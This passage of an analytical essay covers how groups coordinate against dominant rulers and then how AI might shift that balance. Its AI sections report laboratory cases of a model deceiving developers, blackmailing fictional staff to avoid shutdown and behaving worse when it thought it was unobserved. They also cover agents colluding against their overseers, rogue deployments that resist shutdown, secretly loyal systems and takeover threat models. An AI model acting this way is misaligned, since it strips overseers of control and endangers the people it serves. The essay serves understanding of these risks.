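| 18 | About 4% higher |

When there were a few agents, they adapted to the humans. With eight or twelve, neither side fully adapted to the other. With eighteen, the humans moved towards the agents' wording and reported less agreement with the result. The agents had been told to match their partners, so none of them was trying to disrupt the group. When Chen and colleagues told eight agents to stick more firmly to their own wording, agreement fell by a further 9.6%.

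Each condition seems to have involved a single group, so some of the differences between conditions may come from the groups themselves. With a weaker model, eight agents did not reduce agreement. The participants were also trying to agree on a word for a shape, so they had no reason to fear each other. The experiment makes it plausible that a minority of artificial members could stop a group from agreeing on a plan, but it did not test this.

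The outcomes measured in these experiments include trust in a teammate, willingness to speak up and agreement on wording. None of the experiments tested whether hostile personas make people think others are less likely to join a risky action, or whether fewer people then join. Researchers could test this directly by giving Cason and Mui's responders an artificial partner that secretly works for the leader.

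### When nobody believes the messages

People who learn about forgeries and impostors become harder to deceive but also harder to organize. Suppose a woman in the camp receives a message that everyone will attack tonight. If it is genuine, the attack will succeed with probability 0.95. If it is forged, she will walk into a trap. She needs an overall chance of success above 0.75, so she should go only if the probability that the message is genuine is above about 0.79. If the bully forges just over one message for every four genuine ones, she does best to ignore them all, so his forgeries can keep her from joining a real attack even if they don't convince her.

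In 1970 an internal FBI newsletter recommended more interviews with dissenters, partly to convince them that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". An interview could create this suspicion even if the agent learned nothing from it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators of artificial personas may welcome exposure, because it makes people doubt genuine accounts too.

A ruler could then accuse real organizers of being bots, much as the FBI made Albertson look like an informer. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) offers indirect evidence of how much this could hurt them. In groups of three, players divided 12 points, and any two could agree on a division without the third. All the players were human, but some were labelled as AI on the others' screens. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. Final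 agreements included them 83.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% for players labelled as human.

The label thus rarely led to exclusion, and most of the loss came from worse terms. But including an AI in a bargain did not carry the danger of admitting a police agent to a conspiracy. People may also care less about labels when they can see what a group does. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), telling people that one teammate was an AI did not significantly change their ratings of trust, fairness or cohesion in the group.

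Meeting in person protects people against forged messages and artificial personas, though not against human informers. People can also ask a trusted friend to vouch for a stranger, or agree on a password in person and use it to check later messages. The nine people in the camp could do all this in an evening. In a large population, people who trust only those they have met may form many small groups whose members are sure of each other but know nothing about the other groups, including whether they will act.

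## What limits a dominant party that blocks private coordination

Small groups that know nothing about each other can still act on the same day if they all see an event that signals it is time. A ruler who prevents people from planning together therefore still has to worry about events they can all see. Silencing people may also hurt him, because he needs some of them to tell him what is going on and others to trust his promises.

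### Coordinating without talking

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he called such answers focal points. People choose them because they expect each other to look for the obvious answer.

Schelling thought that mobs form in much the same way. Police can often identify and remove leaders beforehand, but they cannot undo an incident that everyone has already noticed. People take the incident as their signal to act, each confident that others will act too.

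A date that everyone already knows can replace much of the talk needed to plan a joint action. If five people each picked one of the next 30 nights at random, the chance that they would all pick the same one would be 1 in 810,000. In China, the anniversaries of failed pro-democracy movements seem to help people choose a date, and the government created those anniversaries itself by crushing the movements. *Focal Moments and Protests in Autocracies* (Carter and Carter, 2020) found nearly 30% more protests on these anniversaries than on a typical day, but no similar increase on other political, cultural, ethnic or religious anniversaries. Carter and Carter argue that people rely on such dates most where repression is harshest, because arranging a date in words is most dangerous there.

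But the police know the dates too. Carter and Carter found that the government was nearly twice as likely to repress protests on these anniversaries. *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression* (2019) attributes more than 20% of dissident detentions in China between 1998 and 2014 to predictable events like these. The police tended to hold these dissidents more briefly and with less legal formality, which suggests they only wanted to keep them away until the date had passed. Dissidents told Radio Free Asia that the authorities guard or detain them up to two weeks before China's National Day.

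An increase of 30% is also small in absolute terms. If a country had ten such anniversaries a year, they would account for about 3.5% of its protests instead of 2.7%. However, these are only the protests that took place despite the detentions, so nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

East Germans had met on Mondays since 1982 to pray for peace at the Church of St Nicholas in Leipzig, so in the autumn of 1989 anyone who wanted to protest knew where to go and when. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann describes demonstrations on thirteen consecutive Mondays, with more than 300,000 people at the peak. According to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, no group organized the gathering of 9 October.

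Unexpected events give the police less time to prepare. In November 2022 a fire in the Chinese city of Ürümqi killed at least ten people, and many Chinese blamed the government's COVID-19 restrictions for trapping them. Protests broke out in several cities, and in Shanghai people gathered on a street named after Ürümqi. Freedom House documented 216 protests against the restrictions that year, peaking in late November. The government effectively abandoned the policy a week after that peak. The protests may not have been the only reason, since the virus was already spreading despite the restrictions.

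Events like these are more useful for coordinating crowds than ambushes, because an anniversary can bring people to a square but cannot settle which of two neighbours should shoot the bully and which should distract his brother.

### Opposition that nobody can see

People may be much readier to form a crowd than anyone realises. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains this through preference falsification, in which social or political pressure leads people to express views in public that they do not hold in private. In his model, people gain from being on the popular side but dislike pretending.

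In a simplified version, let *x* be how much a person privately wants change, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of people she expects to side openly with the opposition. Siding with the opposition is worth *S* + *x* to her, because a larger *S* gives her more company and a larger *x* means she has to pretend less. Siding with the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*). She therefore joins the opposition only if *S* + *x* is greater than 1.

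Suppose everyone's *x* is 0.55, so they will come out against the government only if they expect more than 45% of the others to do so. After years of shortages, their *x* rises to 0.9 and that threshold falls to 10%. The government is now far easier to overthrow, but as long as everyone expects nobody to come out, nobody does, and the streets look as calm as before.

Kuran argues that the opponents are misled as well. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and he fled 16 months later. Ayatollah Khomeini led the revolution from exile, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive it. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

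*Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran's later article, applies the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. The most dramatic case was probably Romania. Nicolae Ceaușescu had for years been able to punish anyone who complained in private, but on 21 December 1989 he called a mass rally in Bucharest to demonstrate his support, and part of the crowd began to jeer. The country heard it live on television, and he fled the next day.

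The theory is easier to apply after a revolution than before one, because a country on the verge of revolution looks much like one where people are content. Even excellent information about people's opinions might not be enough to predict what they will do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, one of whom will riot alone, another if one person is already rioting, another if two are, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who needed one companion needs two instead, only the first person riots, although the two crowds are almost identical.

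Expecting a high turnout can also make people less likely to join a protest. Before a march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told students how many of their fellow students planned to take part. Students who had underestimated the number became less likely to go. The march was legal and fairly safe, so they may have felt that others could do it for them. People who risk prison by protesting have more reason to want others with them.

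Other explanations for 1989 include the Polish pope's visits and the Hungarian reformers who let East Germans escape to the West, both mentioned in an essay in The New York Review of Books. Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising in East Germany in 1953, so Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to send them again gave people good reason to expect less danger. Kuran stresses that no spark can start a revolution unless enough people are already close to joining. Preference falsification may therefore protect a ruler for decades and then stop working within days.

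### What a silent population costs its ruler

People who hide their opinions from each other also hide them from the ruler. According to Kuran, Louis XVI thought on the eve of the French Revolution that his strongest supporters were in the middle class, which was about to rise against him. A ruler who does not know what people resent cannot placate them in time, and officials who fear him have no reason to tell him.

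A dominant party can try to measure discontent in secret. Communist Czechoslovakia polled its citizens and printed the results in an official bulletin. *Now out of Never* quotes the bulletin's warning to researchers that it was "not meant for the public, which means not even for your friends and acquaintances". Secret polling lets the government learn about discontent without letting citizens learn how widely they share it. But for the polls to work, citizens have to believe that their answers are anonymous, and people who fear being overheard may not believe this.

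A ruler can watch what people do instead of asking them what they think. Suppose half the population secretly opposes him, and that 99% of his supporters but only 90% of his opponents attend his parade. About 91% of those who stay away are then opponents, so he can learn who might oppose him by checking who is missing. If he punishes absence so harshly that 99% of opponents come too, the parade is fuller, but he no longer learns anything from attendance because the absentees are no more likely to be opponents than anyone else.

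The dominant party learns more from what people do without thinking of him, such as working slowly or trying to emigrate. Kopstein argues in *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany* that workers resisted the regime day to day but rarely voiced political demands. A factory manager could notice the lost output without overhearing anyone, but he would know less about the reason. Raising wages would not help much if the workers were angry about something else.

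Even a complete record of behaviour would leave out what people would do in different circumstances. In Kuran's model, people with an *x* of 0.55 and people with an *x* of 0.9 behave identically as long as they expect no one to join them. To tell them apart, the ruler could let a small protest go ahead and see how many people came, but that might be the event they had been waiting for.

Still, ignorance harms the bully less than it seems to. His opponents are equally uncertain about each other, which helps deter them from protesting, and he can suppress an open protest without understanding it. He can also let people complain and stop them only from gathering, as the Chinese censors seem to do. He can then learn much of what people no longer say by watching them, though their behavior remains a poor guide to what they would do if they stopped being afraid.

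### Why a leader may want his supporters to talk

A ruler needs help to win power, and his helpers expect to be paid. Once he has won, he would rather keep the money. Myerson (2008) shows in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that a leader can recruit more help if his supporters can overthrow him.

In his numerical example, the ruler of an island receives 90 units of revenue a year. A challenger arrives every five years on average, and the ruler needs the help of captains to defeat him. Each captain loses 5 units by fighting. Everyone discounts the future at 5% a year. A leader with *n* captains who faces a rival with *m* wins with probability *n*<sup>1.5</sup>/(*n*<sup>1.5</sup> + *m*<sup>1.5</sup>).

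If both sides have 30 captains, the leader wins half the time, and each captain needs 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile. The leader pays them 75 a year in total and keeps 15. Allowing for the chance that he loses a later battle, that income is worth 15/(0.25 − 0.2 × 0.5), or 100, to him. If he cheats all of them, he keeps the whole 90 a year until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 90/0.25, or 360.

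What he can gain by cheating depends on how the captains respond:

| If the leader cheats a captain | Value of cheating (keeping his promises is worth 100) | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Only that captain deserts, because the captains cannot communicate | About 115 if he cheats one, 360 if he cheats all | 12 |
| All of them desert him when the next challenger arrives | 360 | 16 |
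| All of them depose him immediately | 0 | 38 |

If rivals have 30 captains each, the captains can work out before they join that a leader who keeps his supporters apart would do better to cheat them one by one, so nobody will fight for him. The captains have to be able to remove him immediately, and hearing about each other's complaints and deserting him later isn't enough. In this model, the leader's promises are believable because his captains can conspire against him.

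However, this only protects the captains. A ruler can let thirty powerful men meet at his court while forbidding everyone else to meet, and he can cheat people outside the court without losing the captains' trust. *Accessing the state* adds that a forum is not enough even for elites, because institutions constrain a dictator only if they shift power towards people who could then challenge him, for instance by giving them high office and its resources.

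Myerson's result also depends on the ruler expecting challengers. As challengers become rarer, he has less reason to keep paying supporters whose only threat is to desert him later. Once established, he may be able to replace promises with threats. Myerson acknowledges that Stalin and Ivan the Terrible terrorised their courtiers by making them too suspicious of each other to act together. He regards such tyrants as exceptions whose early supporters misjudged them, since nobody would knowingly have helped such a man gain power. That explains why a tyrant should find it hard to rise, but it offers little help to people who already live under one.

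The opposition has the same problem. Myerson suggests that a clandestine organisation may need a secure base where activists can meet their leaders, because people who never meet have little reason to trust promises of a later reward. A ruler who breaks up such meetings weakens his rivals, just as he would weaken himself by keeping his own captains apart.

### The people who do the watching

Informers, police officers and soldiers are among the people best placed to overthrow a ruler. They may carry weapons, know whom the police are watching, and can meet for work without arousing suspicion. They also need fewer partners than ordinary citizens, since a few men with access to the palace may be enough.

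After Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrenty Beria controlled the Soviet secret police, one of the largest surveillance organisations in the world, but he failed to discover a plot among his colleagues. Nikita Khrushchev cautiously sounded out the other leaders, and they brought in army officers whom Beria did not control. The officers arrested him at a meeting in June, and the new leadership had him shot in December.

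Myerson cites work by the political scientist Milan Svolik suggesting that how long an authoritarian regime lasts may depend mainly on how vulnerable the ruler is to his inner circle. Carter and Carter note that coups have become less common since the end of the Cold War and that mass protest has become a greater danger, so the threat from the inner circle may be a weaker limit now.

The ruler can appoint watchers to watch the other watchers. If each watches ten people, a million citizens require 100,000 watchers, who require 10,000 more, and so on up to one person at the top. The extra layers add only about 11,000 people. The main difficulty is that the person at the top has access to everything the others report, so the ruler has to trust that person or do the job himself.

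Rulers therefore set up rival security agencies, move commanders around and promote people who have no following of their own. These measures can work. Stalin removed one secret police chief after another and stayed in power until he died. But such measures also weaken the state, because generals who cannot talk to each other, or who were promoted for their incompetence, fight wars badly.

Enforcers can also stop a ruler without conspiring, by failing to carry out an order. On 9 October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig did not attack the demonstrators. In Bucharest the army changed sides the day after the rally. Each soldier can see whether the others are firing, as the people in Inuttiaq's congregation could see who had stopped obeying him.

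A conspiracy among insiders usually helps them more than it helps everyone else. The men who arrested Beria kept the one-party state and ran it themselves. Chimpanzee gangs that defeat an alpha end up with a new one. A ruler may have good reason to fear his enforcers even if they are unlikely to make his subjects' lives better.

### Jokes, songs and neighbours who saw nothing

People under heavy domination often keep talking in ways their masters cannot hear or understand. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James Scott calls this the hidden transcript and contrasts it with the public transcript, how they speak and behave in front of the powerful. Slaves, serfs and peasants expressed anger in places their masters seldom visited. When they had to speak in public, they used anonymous threats, songs, folktales and jokes they could explain away.

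*Thought Provokers* quotes Scott's remark that "the more menacing the power, the thicker the mask". If he is right, a ruler who becomes more frightening sees more deference but has less reason to think it is sincere.

Scott's examples include forms of resistance that need hardly any planning. In one English case, the prosecution could find no one within five miles willing to testify against a blacksmith accused of breaking a dam built to make a fish pond. The neighbours could keep silent without meeting to arrange it, since each only had to know what the others would think of an informer. But this kind of silence is fragile, because a single witness might have been enough to convict the blacksmith.

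Some critics think such talk makes people less likely to rebel because it lets them vent their anger. Scott replies that people often combined it with practical resistance such as poaching. Two deer-stealers about to be hanged claimed openly that deer were wild beasts which the poor had as much right to use as the rich. This argument was presumably not new, and other poachers had been acting on it.

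Poaching falls far short of removing a landlord. The website civilresistance.info, a guide to the literature on nonviolent resistance, notes that scholars have questioned Scott's account of how everyday resistance turns into open revolt. Like gossip, a joke does not show who would join a fight. If it is vague enough to protect the teller from an informer, it may also leave a friend unsure what the teller means. Coded speech therefore works better for sharing a grievance than for gathering enough people to act, unless they have agreed on the code beforehand.

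In Leipzig, people met for prayers at a church for seven years before huge crowds joined them. The meetings did not bring down the government during those years, but they gave people an established place and time to gather once more of them became willing to protest. A ruler who tolerates such meeting places may face no danger from them for years, but to close them all he would have to watch homes, churches and workplaces constantly.

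### Which limits depend on needing other people

Myerson's limit applies only to a ruler who needs supporters, and plots among enforcers threaten him only as long as people do the enforcing. The effect of everyday resistance also depends on how much he needs people's work. Working slowly does much more harm to a ruler who lives off taxes and harvests than to one who lives off oil, though the oil-funded ruler still needs people to pump the oil and guard the wells.

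A dominant party's information problem depends only partly on whether he needs other people. If he needs them to farm or fight for him, he has to know what they will put up with. If he needs nothing from them, he can ignore most of their grievances, but he still has to know whether they are about to attack him.

Focal points and hidden opposition can produce a crowd even if the ruler needs no one in it, but his need for other people matters when he has to deal with that crowd. Soldiers refused to save Ceaușescu, whereas soldiers in Beijing in June 1989 obeyed orders and crushed the protests. A ruler whose weapons did not depend on soldiers would have to fear a crowd only if it could overpower the weapons. The camp bully has no soldiers who might desert him, but five of his neighbours can overpower him.

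## An AI system, or a ruler with one, as the dominant party

Five people can overpower a camp bully because he is not much stronger than any one of them. AI could change this in two ways that writers often treat together. A person or government could use AI against everyone else, or an AI system could pursue its own goals. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, notes that if AI remains a tool with no goals, people have to deal with whoever controls it. A leveling coalition could arrest that person. An AI system with its own goals may run as thousands of copies in several places, so a coalition against it would have to disable the computers running those copies.

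### Replacing the people who might refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers, officials and workers hold some power because they can refuse to cooperate, and their reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on rulers. AI that surpassed the best human experts and could control robots would let a leader replace all of them with systems loyal only to him. Strikes would achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' work. Once in power, the leader could replace even the allies who had helped him.

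Davidson and his colleagues do not expect AI systems to obey leaders unquestioningly by default, since many people will want them to follow the law. But in one scenario they describe, an army in a standoff with a rival power hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. The robots might then carry out some illegal orders.

A ruler would not have to automate his whole army. Suppose he has 5,000 soldiers and needs 1,000 of them to attack a crowd, but only one in ten would do it. He has 500, so he fails. If he replaces 600 soldiers with robots that always obey, he has the robots and 440 of the remaining soldiers. That makes 1,040, which is enough, although 88% of his army is still human. Forethought likewise notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

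Human accomplices have reason to be wary of such a leader. Myerson's captains would not fight for a leader who could safely cheat them afterwards, and an AI army would let him do that. But their wariness protects people only if the leader needs accomplices and they realise what he could do. The report also considers a leader who needs no accomplices. The head of an AI company could have the company's systems make each new generation secretly loyal to him, and an army could later buy some of these systems.

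A ruler with an AI army still has to trust whoever trained it, much as Soviet leaders had to trust Beria. He also has to trust the AI itself. Davidson and his colleagues accept that deceptively misaligned systems, which hide goals their developers did not intend, might help a coup succeed and could later seize power for themselves.

### Reading conversations for disloyalty

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that autocrats currently need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He thinks powerful AI could probably break into any computer system and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. It might also make sense of spoken conversations if a government built or took over enough recording devices. It could list people who disagree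 with the government even if they had never said so, and "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow".

This would catch people before they know how many others agree with them. But Amodei is describing what future AI might do, and he doesn't measure how well it could identify people who have kept their opinions to themselves. Such a list would also have a base-rate problem. If a ruler who depends on people's work imprisoned everyone flagged in the earlier example, he would lose the labour of about 10,000 innocent people. A ruler with an AI workforce would lose very little, so automation could make false alarms easier to tolerate even if it made predictions no more accurate.

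Amodei is also concerned about democracies. He thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. In the past it could not have sorted through so many recordings, but with AI it could use them to assess the loyalties of most citizens. He would support a law against this.

He also fears that too few people will have their "fingers on the button" of an army of drones. Suppose each person the ruler needs has a 20% chance of refusing to help with an atrocity, independently of the others, and the ruler cannot replace anyone who refuses. Everyone will agree about half the time if the ruler needs three people, but only about 1% of the time if the ruler needs twenty.

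### An AI system with ends of its own

Amodei rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power, but he thinks there is a real risk that some systems will turn against people. He mentions laboratory tests in which Anthropic's model Claude deceived its developers or blackmailed fictional employees who were going to shut it down. Some people hope that AI systems will keep each other in check as humans do.

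The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replies that humans maintain a balance of power imperfectly, and largely because they have limits that AI lacks. Each person can be in only one place at a time, has limited physical and mental capacity, and has to rely on others whose interests may differ. People also age and die, and have strong egalitarian instincts. "Humans don't scale," he writes, whereas an AI system with enough hardware can add copies of itself.

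Several of these limits made it possible to ambush a bully, who has to sleep and cannot watch nine neighbours at once. An AI system could assign a copy of itself to each neighbour and watch all of them day and night. Destroying one copy would not stop the rest, although they would all still need computers and electricity.

Mowshowitz also expects copies of the same model to coordinate almost perfectly. Copies with different tasks and information might instead work against each other. However, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated and joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, against their overseers' intentions.

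Other writers argue that existing checks on power assume rough equality. Rost (2026) argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues observe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that strong imbalances of power between human groups have generally turned out badly for the weaker side.

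*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) presents an economic model of a "jungle" in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that is stronger than each human, and always gains from having more, ends up with all the resources. But the model assumes that people cannot form coalitions. If nine people each have a strength of 1 and cannot combine, an AI with a strength of 1.1 can rob them all. If they can combine and their strengths add up, the AI needs a strength of more than 9, so preventing coalitions helps it as much as becoming about eight times as strong.

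### What people could still threaten

Mohseni models humans and AI as two parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, and asks when humans would end up better off than they were before AI existed. If the AI doesn't care about humans, they need leverage, which can come from the AI's dependence on their help or from the damage they could do to it.

Suppose AI makes resources in human hands four times as productive. In Mohseni's model, people then need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as before. We can assume that this is also enough to keep them working. If the AI leaves them that quarter, it keeps 75% of the resources and uses them at full productivity. If it takes everything, it loses their help. It therefore does better by sharing only if losing their help would cut its productivity by more than a quarter. Once it needs no help, it does better by sharing only if people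 could otherwise destroy more than a quarter of what it could produce.

Individuals can seldom do that much damage, so people usually need a coalition to get this kind of leverage. An AI that could stop them from forming one would weaken their last bargaining position. Even if they still could, the same damage would matter less to a more productive AI.

Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI will become less dependent on people as it becomes more capable. If the economy keeps creating new tasks for humans, they could keep their leverage. Mohseni also cites Matthew Barnett's reply that an AI with no need for humans has less reason to harm them. That may be true of deliberate attacks, but such an AI could still compete with people for land and energy.

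The limits on suppression therefore last for different lengths of time:

| Limit | Ruler with an AI workforce | AI system with its own ends |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcers can refuse or conspire | Weakens as machines replace them, but the people who train the machines could betray him | Remains only if copies disagree or people still do some of the enforcing |
| Helpers need believable promises | Matters until he can replace them | Matters while it needs human helpers |
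| Workers can strike or work slowly | Weakens as AI takes over their jobs | Ends once AI can supply and repair its own machines |
| People can hide what they would do | Remains, though better monitoring reduces it | Remains, though better monitoring reduces it |
| Public events can bring people together | Remains, but the crowd has to overcome his machines | Remains, but the crowd has to disable enough computers |
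| The dominant party dies | Remains for him, though AI could continue his policies | Does not apply |

People who have only secrecy and numbers left can still surprise a dominant party, but they need some way to hurt it once they have assembled.

### Coalitions with AI on their side

The weaker parties may have AI too. They could use it to check whether a message is forged or to find people who share a complaint. It could also help with the quorum. Suppose each person in the camp of nine can privately tell a program that she will join if at least four others will. If five or more people pledge, the program announces the plan only to them. Otherwise it deletes the pledges.

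A woman who thinks there is a 0.64 chance that enough others will join would stay out of an ordinary attack, because she needs that chance to be at least 0.75. If she trusts the program, she can safely pledge, since a shortage of volunteers no longer exposes her. But the bully may secretly control the program and beat everyone who pledges. With the same gains and losses as before, she should pledge only if she thinks the chance of this is below about 0.18.

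A ruler may well control the AI that the weaker parties use, because they will probably get it from a few large companies. Forethought warns that a secretly loyal system could give its master's opponents misleading advice. Davidson and his colleagues think a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the most powerful AI, but they expect access to become more concentrated. They recommend that developers share their systems' capabilities with several independent parties, and that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier.

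Amodei argues that defences against an autocrat with AI will work only if they use comparably powerful AI. A balance of power between governments that have such AI is not enough to protect the people they rule, because each government could still use it to repress its own citizens, who would not have it.

### Rival systems and the off switch

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks considers Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchies one of the more promising ways to make AIs cooperate with people, and includes coalitions of AIs among the institutions that could control a dangerous one. Such a coalition would have to be stronger than its target, so it would fail against a system stronger than all the others combined. Its members would also need a reason to protect humans. Hendrycks argues that AIs may favour each other over people, so they might defeat a rival and leave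 humans no better off, much as chimpanzee gangs replace one alpha with another.

Amodei doubts that rival AI systems would be different enough to restrain each other. Companies use similar training methods, which may fail in similar ways, and many systems may derive from a few basic models. Suppose each of five systems has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five are misaligned is 1 in 100,000. If one shared flaw causes every failure, the chance is 1 in 10.

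The simplest reply is that people can still switch AI systems off. According to URIBurner's summary, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, in which they run without permission, but could not make them highly robust against active attempts to shut them down. The assessment predates the July attack and covers only the systems those companies had at the time.

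If one person can use an AI's off switch, no coalition is needed. But suppose the AI has spread to ten data centres and can keep running from any of them. All ten operators would then have to act, and the AI would need to deceive or delay only one of them to keep running. If each operator has an independent 90% chance of acting in time, they have only about a 35% chance of stopping it completely.

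The people who can switch off a ruler's AI may work for him. A supplier can still refuse some uses, as Anthropic did when the US government wanted to use its AI for domestic surveillance and certain autonomous weapons. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), the government responded in February 2026 by banning the company from its contracts. A ruler who can find another supplier, or build the AI himself, can ignore such a refusal.

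### Would an AI that nobody can punish still cooperate?

Wrangham's theory suggests a further worry. If coalitions against bullies helped make humans more cooperative, an AI that could prevent such coalitions would not face the same pressure. The argument needs four premises:

1. Coalitions punished bullies often and severely enough that more cooperative people left more children.
2. This gave people an actual disposition to cooperate, and not just the sense to behave well when others might punish them.
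3. An AI that could prevent coalitions would escape any comparable punishment.
4. Nothing else would give the AI a similar disposition, or maintain one it already had.

Nobody knows whether executions were frequent enough for the first premise to hold. The second is only partly true even on Wrangham's account. He thinks the killings made people less prone to violent outbursts but favoured those who could plan a killing calmly. An AI with both dispositions might be patient and polite but still dangerous.

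The third premise does not imply that the AI would lose values it already had. Someone who becomes a dictator no longer has to fear his neighbours, but he keeps the dispositions he inherited. Selection changes a population over generations by affecting who reproduces, while fear of punishment affects what an individual does now. A dominant AI would stop having to fear punishment at once, but any change in its values would depend on how it and its successors developed.

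The main objection is to the fourth premise. Developers shape an AI's values through training, so the AI does not need a history of social punishment to acquire them. Amodei writes that models acquire humanlike motivations from the human writing they are trained on, and that later training is thought to select among these motivations. An AI might therefore pick up cooperative dispositions that took humans thousands of generations to evolve, but it could also pick up human vindictiveness and ambition.

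Training does not fully avoid the problem in the second premise, because an AI might learn to behave well only when it expects to be observed. Amodei reports that the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's beliefs to make it think nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good values than it seems, though these findings do not show that training generally produces pretence.

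Mohseni gives a reason why even genuine alignment might not last. In the model, AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread at the expense of more generous ones. Aligned systems remain common only if misalignment reliably brings penalties, such as developers retiring the variant or customers leaving. An AI that could prevent these penalties might start with good values, but later versions could lose them. This argument depends on competition between variants, so it would not apply to a single AI that faced no rivals and could keep its own goals from changing.

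None of these authors makes the whole argument. Wrangham explains how coalitions may have changed humans, and Mowshowitz mentions egalitarian instincts without saying where they came from. Mohseni connects sanctions to AI values but does not rely on human evolution. Hendrycks comes closest, arguing that most of the mechanisms that make humans cooperate would not make AIs cooperate with us, partly because people would have little to offer far more capable systems. But he treats reverse dominance hierarchies as a possible remedy, whereas the argument about values is that a powerful enough AI could stop anyone from forming one.
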